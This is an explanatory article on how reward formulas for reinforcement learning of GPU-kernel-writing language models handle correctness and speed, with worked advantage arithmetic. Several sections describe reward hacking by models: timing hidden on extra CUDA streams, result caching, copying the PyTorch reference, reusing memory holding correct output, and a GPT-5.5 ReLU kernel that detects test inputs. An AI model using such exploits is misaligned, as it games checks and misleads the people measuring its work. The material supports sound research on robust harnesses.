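# Correctness gates, caps and log-scaled speedup rewards in reinforcement learning for GPU kernels

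## How does the speed of a generated kernel become a training reward?

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning. Examples include matrix multiplication and ReLU, which replaces every negative number in an array with zero. A kernel splits its work across thousands of threads running at once, and its speed depends on how well the code fits the chip, for instance how much data it keeps in the chip's small, fast memory. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA chips in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. Most machine-learning researchers never write one, because PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, calls kernels that experts have already tuned.

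Tuning takes those experts a long time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and porting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two years after the chips came out. Language models could shorten the wait, but they are trained on little CUDA, which makes up 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of code. However, a computer can check a kernel's output and time it without human help, so several groups have turned to reinforcement learning. The model writes many kernels, a program scores each one, and training makes kernels like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score has to combine correctness and speed into one number, and projects do this in different ways. Some use the plain ratio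 of running times, some cap that ratio or take its logarithm, and some give fixed rewards for passing set speeds.

### What KernelBench measures

Much of this work starts from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025. Each task consists of a short PyTorch class named Model and functions that generate inputs of a fixed shape. The language model has to return a class named ModelNew that computes the same thing faster, usually by calling CUDA code embedded in the Python file. A hundred tasks contain a single operation. Another hundred chain several operations, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU and a bias addition, which a good programmer would fuse into one kernel to keep the data in fast memory. The last fifty are whole networks such as AlexNet. The language model may choose which operations to rewrite and which to leave to PyTorch, and it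 can easily abuse this freedom.

Very large speedups can be legitimate. For example, a kernel can multiply a diagonal matrix by a dense one by scaling each row of the dense matrix, which avoids a full matrix multiplication where almost all the terms are zero. Ouyang and colleagues found a generated kernel that does this and runs 13× faster than PyTorch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a 64× speedup from the same idea in *CUDA-L1*.

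The program that turns a model's answer into a measurement is the harness. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, a project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, describe a typical order of steps:

1. The harness checks that the answer has the required format, which in Kevin's case means CUDA code inside the Python file, and searches it for known cheats.
2. It compiles the code and runs it. CUDA-L1's harness also throws out any kernel that takes more than 1000 times as long as the reference.
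3. It compares the kernel's output with the reference's output on random inputs.
4. It times both programs and divides the reference's time by the kernel's time.

A kernel that fails before the last step gets no timing and earns nothing, even if one syntax fix would have saved it.

The correctness check doesn't prove that a kernel is correct. No program can decide in general whether two pieces of code always give the same answer, so the harness tests a sample of inputs. Ouyang and colleagues chose five random inputs after a trial with 100 generated kernels. Testing on five inputs gave the same verdicts as testing on 100, because kernels that produced wrong values did so on every input. But the models that generated those kernels had not been trained against the check. Li and colleagues found five inputs insufficient for their purposes and used 1000.

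Testing a kernel on more inputs doesn't help if they all come from the same narrow range. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard test inputs are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognises the shape of the test input and returns the input unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers. The kernel passed the check with a measured speedup of 374×. Zhang and colleagues therefore also test each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They were only benchmarking GPT-5.5, so the exploit appeared without any reinforcement learning on that harness.

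KernelBench runs each program three times to warm up the GPU, then times 100 more runs and takes the mean. If the reference needs 2 milliseconds and the kernel needs 1, the speedup is 2×. Anything below 1× is slower than PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues report timings that vary by less than 3% around the mean. Li and colleagues saw much more noise, enough to disrupt training. To reduce the noise, they give every candidate its own GPU, interleave its runs with the reference's in random order for 30 minutes, split the measured ratios into seven buckets, and take the median of the bucket averages.

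Even with noiseless timing, a slow reference inflates the speedup. PyTorch has a setting, TF32, that sends matrix multiplications to faster circuits on the chip at slightly lower precision, and KernelBench leaves it off. Zhang and colleagues estimate that switching it on makes the reference more than 1.5× faster on 24% of the tasks. With that setting and their stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup falls from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. With TF32 off in the reference, a kernel that just calls NVIDIA's matrix library with the fast circuits on would get a large speedup, though its code would be no better than what PyTorch users get by turning on TF32.

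### How the number changes the model

The obvious reward is the speedup over a baseline. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes it as the usual choice and lists three earlier approaches that use it. Kevin adds a small fixed bonus for correctness to the speedup, and CUDA-L1 rescales the speedup and then clips it.

A language model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Once an attempt is finished, policy-gradient training raises the probabilities of all its tokens if the attempt did better than expected and lowers them if it did worse. The advantage is the number that sets the direction and strength of this change. Every token in an attempt usually gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless comment in a fast kernel as much as the clever memory layout.

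The expectation has to come from somewhere. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Kevin's single-turn training (one attempt per kernel, with no feedback) samples 16 kernels per task this way. The advantage of attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, is

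advantageᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the reward is the plain speedup and a group contains four kernels. Two fail and score 0, one matches the speed of the PyTorch reference (1×), and one runs at 3×. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Training pushes the model away from the failures and towards the fast kernel. The kernel that matches the reference has an advantage of zero, so it doesn't contribute to the update.

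PPO, the older method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction. A kernel's advantage under PPO therefore depends on what the value model has learned throughout training, while under GRPO it depends on the few other kernels in its group.

Both methods also contain a clip, which limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. The clip is easy to confuse with a cap on the reward, but it doesn't change the reward. In Kevin, moving the probability outside the range of 0.8 to 1.28 times its old value brings no further gain.

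In Kevin's final training run, the model gets four turns at each kernel and sees the compiler errors and timings from earlier turns. Each turn's reward is its own score plus a discounted sum of the later scores, with a factor of 0.4 per turn, so a broken kernel still earns some reward if it leads to a fast one. An exploit on turn three also raises the rewards for the first two turns. Baronio and colleagues run 16 of these four-turn sequences per task and normalise the rewards over all 64 kernels.

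CUDA-L1 uses the score in both the training update and the prompt. Li and colleagues observed that in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward only scales the update and is not shown to the model. So they also put earlier kernels and their scores into the prompt, favouring high-scoring kernels, and ask the model to work out why one outperformed the other. A kernel with a falsely high score would therefore strengthen the wrong behaviour and, quite possibly, reappear in a later prompt as a good example.

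### Inflating exploits and copying exploits

An exploit is a kernel that earns reward through a flaw in the harness rather than through real speed. Exploits of GPU harnesses come in two kinds, which put very different speedups into the formula above. An inflating exploit makes the measured speedup larger than the real one, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. A copying exploit has the reference implementation do the work, so it is scored as a correct kernel with a speedup of about 1×.

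The best-documented exploit that inflates measured speedup comes from CUDA-L1. A CUDA program can place work on several queues, called streams, but KernelBench started and stopped its clock only on the main stream. Early in training, the model began to produce kernels that gave correct output but computed on extra streams, so the clock stopped while the GPU was still busy. Li and colleagues found this in 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%), and it produced an entirely artificial overall speedup of 18×. They fixed it by making the clock wait for every stream. Their final model, trained and tested after this fix, averages a 3.12× speedup, with a median of 1.42×.

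They describe other exploits from the same period. In result caching, the kernel stores its output under the memory address of the input and returns the stored copy when another input has the same address. The new input holds different numbers, so the cached answer should fail the correctness check, but the check tolerates small differences at each position, and a few cached answers fell within the tolerance. Other kernels shrank the task's parameters, such as the batch size or a matrix dimension, and were fast because they did less work. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), a blog post by the same team, reports that over 30% of generated kernels contained an attempted hack of some kind.

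Baronio and colleagues found a less obvious flaw in KernelBench. It ran the reference first, and the tested kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its output, still holding the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. They fixed this by running the tested kernel first. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) again reports AI agents hiding work on unsynchronised streams and exploiting the repetitive timing loop.

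Some cases are hard to classify. The 120× kernel that DeepReinforce presents as its most impressive result checks whether one of the task's settings equals zero and, if so, skips the entire computation. This does save time, and the harness accepts the answer. Zhang and colleagues later dropped three KernelBench tasks because their references output zero for every input, which suggests that the fault in such cases lies with the task at least as much as with the kernel.

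In Baronio and colleagues' early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model kept reusing the PyTorch reference. It copied the code outright, wrote a broken CUDA kernel inside an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, or defined a class that inherited the reference's code. All three approaches give correct results at about 1.0× the reference's speed, and the model failed to learn.

The advantage formula explains this. If 15 of 16 attempts in a group fail, one copies the reference, and the reward is the plain speedup, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The copy therefore gets an advantage of about 3.9, more than twice that of the legitimate 3× kernel in the group of four, where a copy would have had an advantage of zero. Baronio and colleagues likewise explain that when the model can't write correct kernels, the hacked ones are likely the only ones with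 a positive reward, so normalisation reinforces them disproportionately.

They switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could already write some correct kernels. It still avoided some of the work, for example by fusing a task's lighter operations and leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch, until they gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators. Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write kernels in the Triton language, treats copying as an easy way to earn reward without learning anything. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack. Several are disguised copying, in which the code calls PyTorch's own operator and then passes the result through a custom kernel that does nothing, or defines a kernel and never runs it.

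Each project fixed the exploits it found, but Li and colleagues remark that nobody can anticipate such exploits before training and that they are discovered only while it runs. Some kernel will therefore probably pass every check with a false speedup of 18×, or with an empty 1.0×. After that, the measurement affects the update only through the formula that converts it into a reward.

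## What does a correctness gate do to the reward?

A correctness gate rewards speed only if the kernel passes the correctness check. Speed can't be the whole reward, because the fastest possible kernel is one that computes nothing. The designer must still choose the reward for a correct kernel before its speed counts, and the reward or penalty for a wrong one. These amounts determine how much risk is worth taking, and so whether training favours ambitious kernels or safe ones that barely match PyTorch's speed.

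### A bonus for correct kernels

Kevin has one of the simplest formulas. Baronio and colleagues give each kernel the score

score = 0.3 × C + C × (reference's time / kernel's time)

where C is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for a wrong one. A correct kernel that matches PyTorch scores 1.3, and one that runs twice as fast scores 2.3. A wrong kernel scores 0 however fast it is. The formula has no cap and no logarithm, so a correct kernel with a measured speedup of 100× scores 100.3. At the ICLR 2026 conference, Baronio and colleagues reported the same headline results as in the 2025 paper: training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53× to 1.10×.

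The weights were chosen by trying several on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Without the 0.3 for correctness, a correct kernel 50 times slower than PyTorch would score 0.02, hardly better than a crash. With it, every correct kernel scores at least 0.3 higher than any wrong one, which steers a model that is still learning to write working code toward correct kernels, even slow ones.

The bonus also makes caution pay better. Suppose the model can approach a task in two ways. The safe way always produces a correct kernel at 1×. The risky way produces a 2× kernel with probability *p* and a wrong one otherwise. If the bonus is *b*, the safe way earns *b* + 1 and the risky way earns *p*(*b* + 2) on average. The risky way is the better choice only if

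*p* > (*b* + 1) / (*b* + 2)

| Correctness bonus | Safe 1× kernel | 2× kernel, if correct | Success rate at which the risk breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.3 (Kevin) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

An undetected copying exploit also scores as a correct 1× kernel, so it earns the share of the 2× kernel's reward shown in the last column. A large bonus makes copying relatively more attractive too.

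Most of the caution comes from the gate itself, because even with no bonus, the risky kernel has to work half the time to break even. Baronio and colleagues saw the effect in single-turn training, where the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. The correct kernels were not very fast, which the researchers attributed to the model optimising for correctness and avoiding risky approaches.

A more direct test of the bonus comes from Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TritonRL*, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton. For comparison with their own method, they also trained models on a weighted average,

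reward = β × C + (1 − β) × speedup

with the speedup limited to 2× and set to zero for wrong kernels. Up to a constant factor, Kevin's score has a β of about 0.23. In the two-way example, the risky kernel now breaks even at 1 / (2 − β), which is 50% when β is 0 and 91% when β is 0.9. Woo and colleagues tested each model on KernelBench's hundred single-operation tasks with ten attempts per task. With β at 0, the model found a correct kernel for 65 tasks and a kernel of at least 2× for 15. With β at 0.9, it found a correct kernel for 75 and a 2× kernel for 11.

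The arithmetic predicts this direction, but the evidence is weak. A difference of four tasks out of a hundred could easily be chance, and the number of tasks on which the model at least matched PyTorch varied between 29 and 35 with no clear trend. Rewarding correctness alone (β = 1) gave 70 correct tasks, fewer than β = 0.9. The choice of weight seems to matter less than the example suggests, at least over the range a sensible designer would consider.

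### Paying for the share of the work

*Dr. Kernel* has a bonus of 1, more than three times Kevin's, and a limit on the speedup:

reward = C × (1 + min(speedup, 3) + PR)

The paper says the limit keeps training stable and protects against timing errors, and that current models rarely get beyond 3× anyway. PR, the profiling ratio, is the fraction of total GPU time spent in kernels that the model wrote.

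PR is meant to discourage the model from leaving the expensive operations to PyTorch, a habit that Kevin's model also showed. Dr. Kernel calls this lazy optimisation. A lazy kernel is correct and runs at about 1×, so it earns both the bonus and the speed term. In training without PR, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share reaching 1.2× stalled after about 100 steps. The model's own code accounted for 0.014% of GPU time in one lazy kernel and 86.15% in a kernel that properly fused the operations.

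These two figures change the calculation above. With a bonus of 1 and no PR, a 2× kernel must succeed 67% of the time to be worth attempting. With PR, a 1× kernel gets a reward of 2.00 and a 2× kernel with the fused kernel's share of GPU time gets 3.86, so the break-even rate drops to 52%. PR offsets most of the increase in the break-even rate caused by the larger bonus.

An obvious worry is that the model could raise PR by making its own code slower, since slow code takes up more of the total time. *Dr. Kernel* answers that PR can't exceed 1, so the speedup term dominates. A little algebra supports this, at least below the limit. Let the reference take one unit of time, let the parts left to PyTorch take *r*, and let the generated code take *g*. Then the speedup is 1/(*r* + *g*), PR is *g*/(*r* + *g*), and together they come to

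(1 + *g*) / (*r* + *g*)

This falls as *g* grows whenever *r* is less than 1, so slowing down never increases the reward. That condition holds as long as the leftover parts take less time than the whole reference did.

Above 3×, the model can raise its reward by slowing its own code, because the speed term no longer changes. For example, a kernel with *r* and *g* both at 0.05 runs at 10×, has a PR of 0.5, and gets a reward of 4.5. If the model slowed its own code until the whole kernel ran at 3×, PR would rise to 0.85 and the reward to 4.85. The flaw is small because such kernels are rare, but it shows that terms that are harmless separately can interact.

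The researchers also use PR to decide which attempts enter the training update. They drop kernels with a PR below 0.3, keep all those above 0.4, and keep those in between with a probability that rises from 0 to 1. The share of kernels reaching 1.2× rose when they added PR to the reward and filtered by it, but not from steadier training alone.

*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows Dr. Kernel's setup with the reward C × (1 + speedup + PR), though the formula as written omits the limit of 3. It also keeps a library of optimisation techniques that the model can consult. A technique enters the library only if the measured speedup improves enough within an attempt, and improves again when the model retries the task with the technique in its prompt. A filter rejects any technique that amounts to falling back on PyTorch. The retry would catch a one-off timing error, but not a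 harness flaw that inflates the speedup every time.

### What counts as correct

C multiplies everything else in all these formulas, so the reward depends heavily on what C checks. Because code can produce matching outputs without doing the task in Triton, Woo and colleagues multiply C by a validity check with two parts. A rule-based program looks for Triton kernels and for calls to PyTorch's own operators, and a second language model judges whether the Triton code does the task. The check rejects, for example, code that multiplies two matrices with PyTorch and then passes the result through a Triton kernel that only copies data.

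AutoTriton, another 8-billion-parameter Triton model, was rewarded only for correctness during training. Woo and colleagues found that it answered 94% of KernelBench's hundred multi-operation tasks correctly when scored without the judge and the rule against PyTorch calls, but only 1% with them. Nearly all its apparent successes called PyTorch to do the work. TritonRL's own model was trained with the full check, but only on single-operation tasks, and its score also fell, from 77% to 23%. So a strict gate in training reduced the reliance on PyTorch but did not eliminate it on harder tasks.

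*Dr. Kernel* calls a language-model judge imprecise and checks by running the code instead. Its harness records every Triton kernel that launches and sets C to 0 if none does. The harness runs the code in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes because one generated kernel skipped the real computation in training mode and so appeared fast. Without this check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps. The copying kernel in Woo and colleagues' example would still pass, because it does launch. It would then earn a low PR, provided that the copy takes much less time than the multiplication.

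A correctness gate doesn't stop an exploit that inflates the measured speedup but produces correct output. A CUDA-L1 kernel hid its work on extra streams, but its output was correct, so C is 1 and the gate doesn't reduce the false speedup. For a false speedup of 18×, Kevin's formula would give a reward of 18.3.

### Penalties for wrong kernels

In single-turn training with GRPO, penalizing wrong kernels is equivalent to giving correct ones a bonus of the same size. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant added to every reward. Kevin's reward could be −0.3 for a wrong kernel and the plain speedup for a correct one, and every advantage would stay the same. CUDA Agent's −1 for failure is, in effect, a correctness bonus.

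The size of the penalty needs more care when the speed term can also go negative. Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, built KernelPro, a system that searches for fast kernels without training a model. It grows a tree in which every node is a finished kernel, and a language model repeatedly repairs or improves the kernels that the search selects. The search prefers nodes whose average reward is high, counting everything descended from them, with an allowance for nodes it has rarely tried. Each kernel's reward is:

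- ln(speedup) if the kernel is correct
- −2 if it runs but gives the wrong output
- −3 if it crashes or fails to compile

The logarithm of the speedup is 0 at 1×, 0.69 at 2× and −0.69 at half speed. Gai and colleagues want the gap between 0 and −2 to keep almost-correct kernels from ever dominating correct ones, so the search doesn't waste effort on broken code.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a correct kernel scores higher than a wrong one. The logarithm has no lower limit, and it falls to −2, the score for a wrong kernel, at a speedup of e⁻² ≈ 0.135, where the kernel takes about 7.4 times as long as the reference. A correct kernel that takes ten times as long scores −2.3. Below a speedup of about 0.05, a correct kernel scores worse than code that doesn't compile.

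This probably doesn't happen often. In one of KernelPro's searches, 43 failures came before the first working kernel, which ran at 0.75× and so scored −0.29, and two rounds of improvement took it to 2.79×. Before Kevin's training, its base model produced a correct kernel in 11% of its eight-turn attempts, and the average speedup with failures counted as zero was 0.08×, so the best correct kernel in a successful attempt averaged roughly 0.7×. But CUDA-L1's harness has a rule against kernels 1000 times slower than the reference, which suggests that very slow kernels do occur. A slow correct kernel is also often what the search should refine, since it only needs to be made faster. Replacing any logarithm below −1.9 with −1.9 would restore the intended order. Even without that change, the damage is limited because KernelPro returns the best kernel in the whole tree.

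The tiers also discourage risk. Starting from a safe 1× kernel, an attempt at 2× must succeed at least 74% of the time to avoid lowering the average reward if its failures give wrong output, and 81% if they crash. Both thresholds are higher than under Kevin's score. The search partly compensates with an allowance for rarely tried nodes, which Kevin's reward lacks.

Gai and colleagues also write that using measured speed, instead of letting the model grade its own answers as an earlier search method did, eliminates the risk of reward hacking. That claim is too strong. A harness measured a 374× speedup for GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, with no self-grading or training involved. If such a kernel passed KernelPro's checks, it would score 5.9, against 0.69 for a real 2× speedup.

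### Partial credit for code that compiles

Under a hard gate, nearly correct code earns the same reward as nonsense. If every attempt in a group earns 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. A natural remedy is to give small rewards for partial progress. In the blog post announcing Kevin-32B, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe trying this on smaller models, with intermediate rewards for code that parsed, compiled or ran.

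Giving partial credit for intermediate steps backfired, because the model over-optimised those steps and produced, for example, kernels that compiled but did not give correct results. Group normalisation helps to explain why. If only one of 16 attempts earns anything, its advantage is about 3.9 whether it earned 0.5 or 0.01. Reducing the credit therefore doesn't reduce its effect in these groups, which are where the model most needs guidance. A kernel that merely compiles, if it is the only one in its group to earn credit, gets the same advantage as the only correct kernel in another group.

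CudaPerf and AMDKernelVault, two other kernel-writing projects, still give partial credit. The case for partial credit is strongest when the model almost never writes a correct kernel, because it may then be the only signal. Baronio and colleagues instead handled that situation by starting from a stronger model.

Their four-turn training rewards a broken kernel only if it leads to a correct one, because each turn's reward includes a share of the later scores. A kernel that fails on turn one and becomes a correct 1× kernel on turn two earns 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 for turn one, even if the last two turns fail. A kernel that compiles but never becomes correct earns 0, whereas a compile reward would give it credit.

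They tried several ways of assigning reward to each turn. Giving each turn only its own score failed to reward early kernels that led to good ones. Giving every turn the best score in the sequence ignored each turn's contribution. Since they cared only about the fastest kernel, they expected the maximum of the discounted later scores to work better than the sum, but the sum with a discount factor of 0.4 improved the most over eight turns. The maximum with a discount factor of 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns.

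The multi-turn model also avoided some of the caution described above. Given 16 parallel attempts of eight turns each, it and the single-turn model both solved 82% of the test tasks, but its mean speedup was 1.10×, compared with 0.85× for the single-turn model. A likely reason is that a risky attempt does less harm when the model has another turn to fix a failure.

### Subtracting the error

All the designs so far decide between correct and wrong before they look at speed. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L2*, instead put the size of the error into the reward. Their system, a successor to CUDA-L1, writes kernels for half-precision matrix multiplication, in which each number takes up 16 bits. In its last training stage, the reward is

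reward = average over test runs of (reference's time / kernel's time − α × error) − β × code length

The error is the largest difference between an entry of the kernel's output and the same entry computed on the CPU in 32-bit precision. Su and colleagues don't say how large α is.

An error term is useful in the reward for matrix multiplication because computers round after every addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, so no fast kernel will match the reference exactly. A gate therefore has to allow some tolerance, and it ignores all differences within it. An error term keeps pushing the model towards accuracy whether or not the result is within that tolerance.

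The drawback is that extra speed can now make up for error. If α is 1, an exact kernel with a 1.2× speedup gets a reward of 1.2, while a 1.5× kernel whose worst entry is off by 0.2 gets 1.3. In general, an extra speedup of *x* offsets an extra error of *x*/α. Since the formula doesn't limit the speedup, a sufficiently fast kernel can make up for any error.

Whether a given α deters wrong answers also depends on the size of the matrices. If the inputs are zeros and ones in equal proportion, each output entry is the sum of K products and averages K/4, where K is the dimension that the two matrices share. CUDA-L2 covers values of K from 64 to 16,384. A kernel that returned all zeros would be off by about 16 on a typical entry in the smallest case and by about 4,096 in the largest. With α at 0.01, the worst entry in a small case would lower the reward by about 0.3, so an all-zeros kernel with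 a 2× speedup would earn 1.7, more than a correct kernel with a 1.5× speedup. In the largest case, returning zeros would lower the reward by more than 40.

Whether this can happen in practice depends on a separate test. Su and colleagues multiply random matrices of zeros and ones and require exact equality wherever the true answer is below 2048, because half precision represents every whole number up to that point exactly. One mismatch in any trial makes the kernel incorrect. This test is much stricter than the usual tolerance, but it is part of their definition of a successful kernel, not of the reward formula. If training discards every kernel that fails the test before scoring, the all-zeros kernel gets no reward and the error term only ranks kernels that pass.

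In that case the gate and the error term would complement each other. A kernel can add up its products in 16-bit or 32-bit precision, and Su and colleagues accept both. Both are exact on whole numbers below 2048, so the test can't distinguish them. On fractional inputs, the 16-bit sums will usually drift further from the reference, and the error term accounts for this. Without the gate, the formula does little to guard against kernels that are both very wrong and very fast.

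For large matrices, the model came to favour CuTe, an NVIDIA library that expresses complicated memory layouts in few lines. Su and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty on code length. Baronio and colleagues tried a length penalty for Kevin and found that it made the model worse, but their penalty applied to the whole response, including the reasoning, while CUDA-L2's applies only to the code.

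### Paying the plan and the code separately

Woo and colleagues' own method splits the reward. A model's answer consists of a plan, in which it reasons about how to make the kernel fast, followed by the code. With V as the validity check described above, they pay

- the plan's tokens: V × C × min(speedup, 2)
- the code's tokens: V × C

The code gets no reward for speed. They reason that the code only carries out the plan, so a faithful implementation of a slow plan should not lose reward for the plan's slowness. They set the limit of 2× to keep extreme values from destabilising training. Each part's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, whereas Kevin also divides by the standard deviation.

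In the two-way example, the split gives the code tokens no extra reward for a 2× kernel over a 1× one, so any incentive to take risks comes through the plan.

On the hundred single-operation tasks, the split reward gave a correct kernel on 78 and a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch on 36. No weighted average exceeded 75 on the first measure or 35 on the second. Woo and colleagues conclude that splitting beats every weighted average on both correctness and speed, but the margins are small, and the weighted average with β at 0 gave a speedup of at least 2× on 15 tasks, against 13 for the split reward. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support for splitting in the conference version of *TritonRL*, where they tried all four ways of assigning the two rewards to the plan and the code. Rewarding the plan for speed and the code for correctness did best on both the single-operation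 and the multi-operation tasks.

The split protects correct code from a bad plan, but a good plan still gets a reward of 0 when the code is wrong, because the plan's reward contains C. Woo and colleagues object to this same outcome under a single reward, giving the example of a model that proposes a clever memory layout and then makes an indexing error, and is punished for both. A separate setting helps the plan by giving its updates a tenth of the weight of the code's updates, so that the model has time to learn to implement its plans before training discards them. The number of correct tasks fell from 78 to 71 with equal weights, and to 72 with no updates to the plan.

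## What goes wrong when the reward is the plain speedup ratio?

The speedup ratio is between 0 and 1 for every kernel slower than PyTorch, but has no upper limit for faster ones. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds. Making a kernel five times as fast raises its speedup from 0.1× to 0.5× if it started at 100 milliseconds, but from 1× to 5× if it started at 10. In general, a 1% cut in running time raises the ratio by about 1% of its current value, so the same cut adds 64 times as much reward at a speedup of 64× as at 1×.

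Many generated kernels are slower than the baseline, so their speedup ratios are squeezed between 0 and 1. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of model-written kernels, 46.6% of the correct kernels run slower than PyTorch and the median speedup is 1.0008×.

### A few kernels set the average

The speedups of CUDA-L1's final kernels for KernelBench's 250 tasks are spread out at the high end. The median is 1.42×, and the middle half of the kernels have speedups between 1.17× and 2.25×. The mean is 3.12×, well above what three quarters of the kernels achieve, because a few kernels are much faster than the rest. The fastest, at 120×, contributes 120/250 = 0.48 to the mean. The ten largest speedups, listed by Li and colleagues, make up 43% of the total, and the other 240 kernels average about 1.86×.

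Outliers like these can reverse a comparison. When Li and colleagues moved the kernels from the A100 GPU they had trained on to the newer H100, the median speedup fell to 1.32× but the mean rose to 3.85×, with one kernel reaching 368×. Without the fastest kernel on each GPU, the means would be about 2.65× on the A100 and 2.39× on the H100.

CUDA-L1 also uses speedups to choose which earlier kernels to put in its prompts, and there large ratios count for even more. Li and colleagues sort the kernels into buckets by score and draw two different buckets, with

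probability of a bucket ∝ exp((bucket's mean score − average over all buckets) / τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. They subtract the average to keep the absolute size of the scores from dominating the choice. But the subtraction scales every bucket's weight by the same factor, which cancels out, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Even with τ at 10, a bucket around 64× would have roughly 500 times the weight of a bucket around 2×. The damage is limited because the two kernels must come from different buckets, so the extreme bucket can fill only one of the two places.

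### Real gains, timing errors and exploits

A speedup of 50× or 100× can come from a real gain, a timing error or an exploit, and the reward formula scores all three the same.

CUDA-L1's diagonal-matrix kernel is a real improvement over the reference. The reference takes the 4096 diagonal entries, builds the full matrix and runs an ordinary matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1's model replaced this with one line of PyTorch that scales the rows directly. For an N × N diagonal matrix and an N × M dense one, this reduces the number of multiplications from N²M to NM, here by a factor of 4096. The measured speedup is only 64×, probably because the short version spends nearly all its time moving data to and from memory. Its output is correct for every input, but it would save nothing for a programmer who was already scaling the rows directly.

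Timing errors are harder to see. Li and colleagues timed each kernel for half an hour and still got occasional false large speedups from fluctuations in the GPU. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's chips, bounds its speed reward partly because of noisy timings, just-in-time compilation and automatic tuning. If a library compiles or tunes itself during its first few runs and the harness times those runs, the reference can look slow. Timing errors matter more on small inputs, because the ratio divides by the kernel's running time, which is then short. If a kernel takes 5 microseconds, an error of 2.5 microseconds can double its speedup. Baronio and colleagues found that many KernelBench tasks used quite small inputs for timing, so they enlarged the inputs.

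A large ratio may also hold on only one machine. In *KernelBenchX*, a kernel's best speedup across machines is typically 2.15 times its worst, and 21.4 times in the most extreme case.

Exploits can produce the largest ratios, such as the 374× of GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found kernels with false speedups of 50× to 120× on KernelBench. Their system, which searches for fast kernels without training a model, averaged 3.13× on the 200 tasks in the first two levels. When they removed the more than 80 tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49×. Seven of CUDA-L1's ten largest speedups are on tasks from those two levels, and six of those seven tasks are among the ones they removed.

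However, their list mixes tasks that a model can cheat on with tasks that merely have an inefficient reference, such as the diagonal-matrix task. Lange and colleagues' own system reached 51× on that task, and they present the kernel as an example of exploiting the benchmark, whereas Li and colleagues present their kernel for it as a showcase. *KernelFoundry* (2026), another search system, argues that tasks with an inefficient reference can stay because the comparison is still fair. Removing only the tasks with nearly constant outputs, or outputs that barely depend on the input, would leave 223 of the 250.

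That seems right for a benchmark, where everyone is measured against the same reference, but it leaves open whether a model in training should get a reward of 64 for spotting one wasteful line.

CUDA-L1's 120× kernel skips a computation whose answer is always zero, which puts it between a real gain and an exploit. The always-zero tasks that Zhang and colleagues dropped also include the one on which CUDA-L1 got its third-largest speedup, 31.3×. Without these two kernels, CUDA-L1's mean speedup would be about 2.5×.

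The 120× kernel also shows that a small saving in time can greatly increase the reward. When Li and colleagues switched its optimisations on and off, skipping the computation gave a 29.2× speedup, and adding three small savings, such as preparing the block of zeros in advance, raised it to 120.9×. Those three savings cut the kernel's running time from 3.4% of the reference's to 0.8%. A plain ratio therefore adds 92 to the reward for saving 2.6% of the reference's time, but adds only 1 for doubling the speed of a kernel that matches PyTorch, which saves 50%.

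### Easy tasks earn more

Even when every speedup is measured correctly, the ratio depends on the task as much as on the model's skill. *CUDA Agent* abandons the plain speedup partly because operators differ so much in how hard they are to optimise that the ratio is an unreliable guide to code quality.

On the diagonal-matrix task, for example, almost any kernel that scales the rows will earn more than 10, and writing it carefully adds only a point or so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 13× kernel in the original KernelBench paper with no special training. *SemRep* (2026) compares a Claude 3.5 Sonnet kernel with one from its own model on the same GPU. Claude's kernel does more index arithmetic and makes an unnecessary pass over the output, yet it reaches 12.2×, against 13.2× for the better-written one. *KernelZero* (2026), another kernel-writing project, reports 13.59× on an A100.

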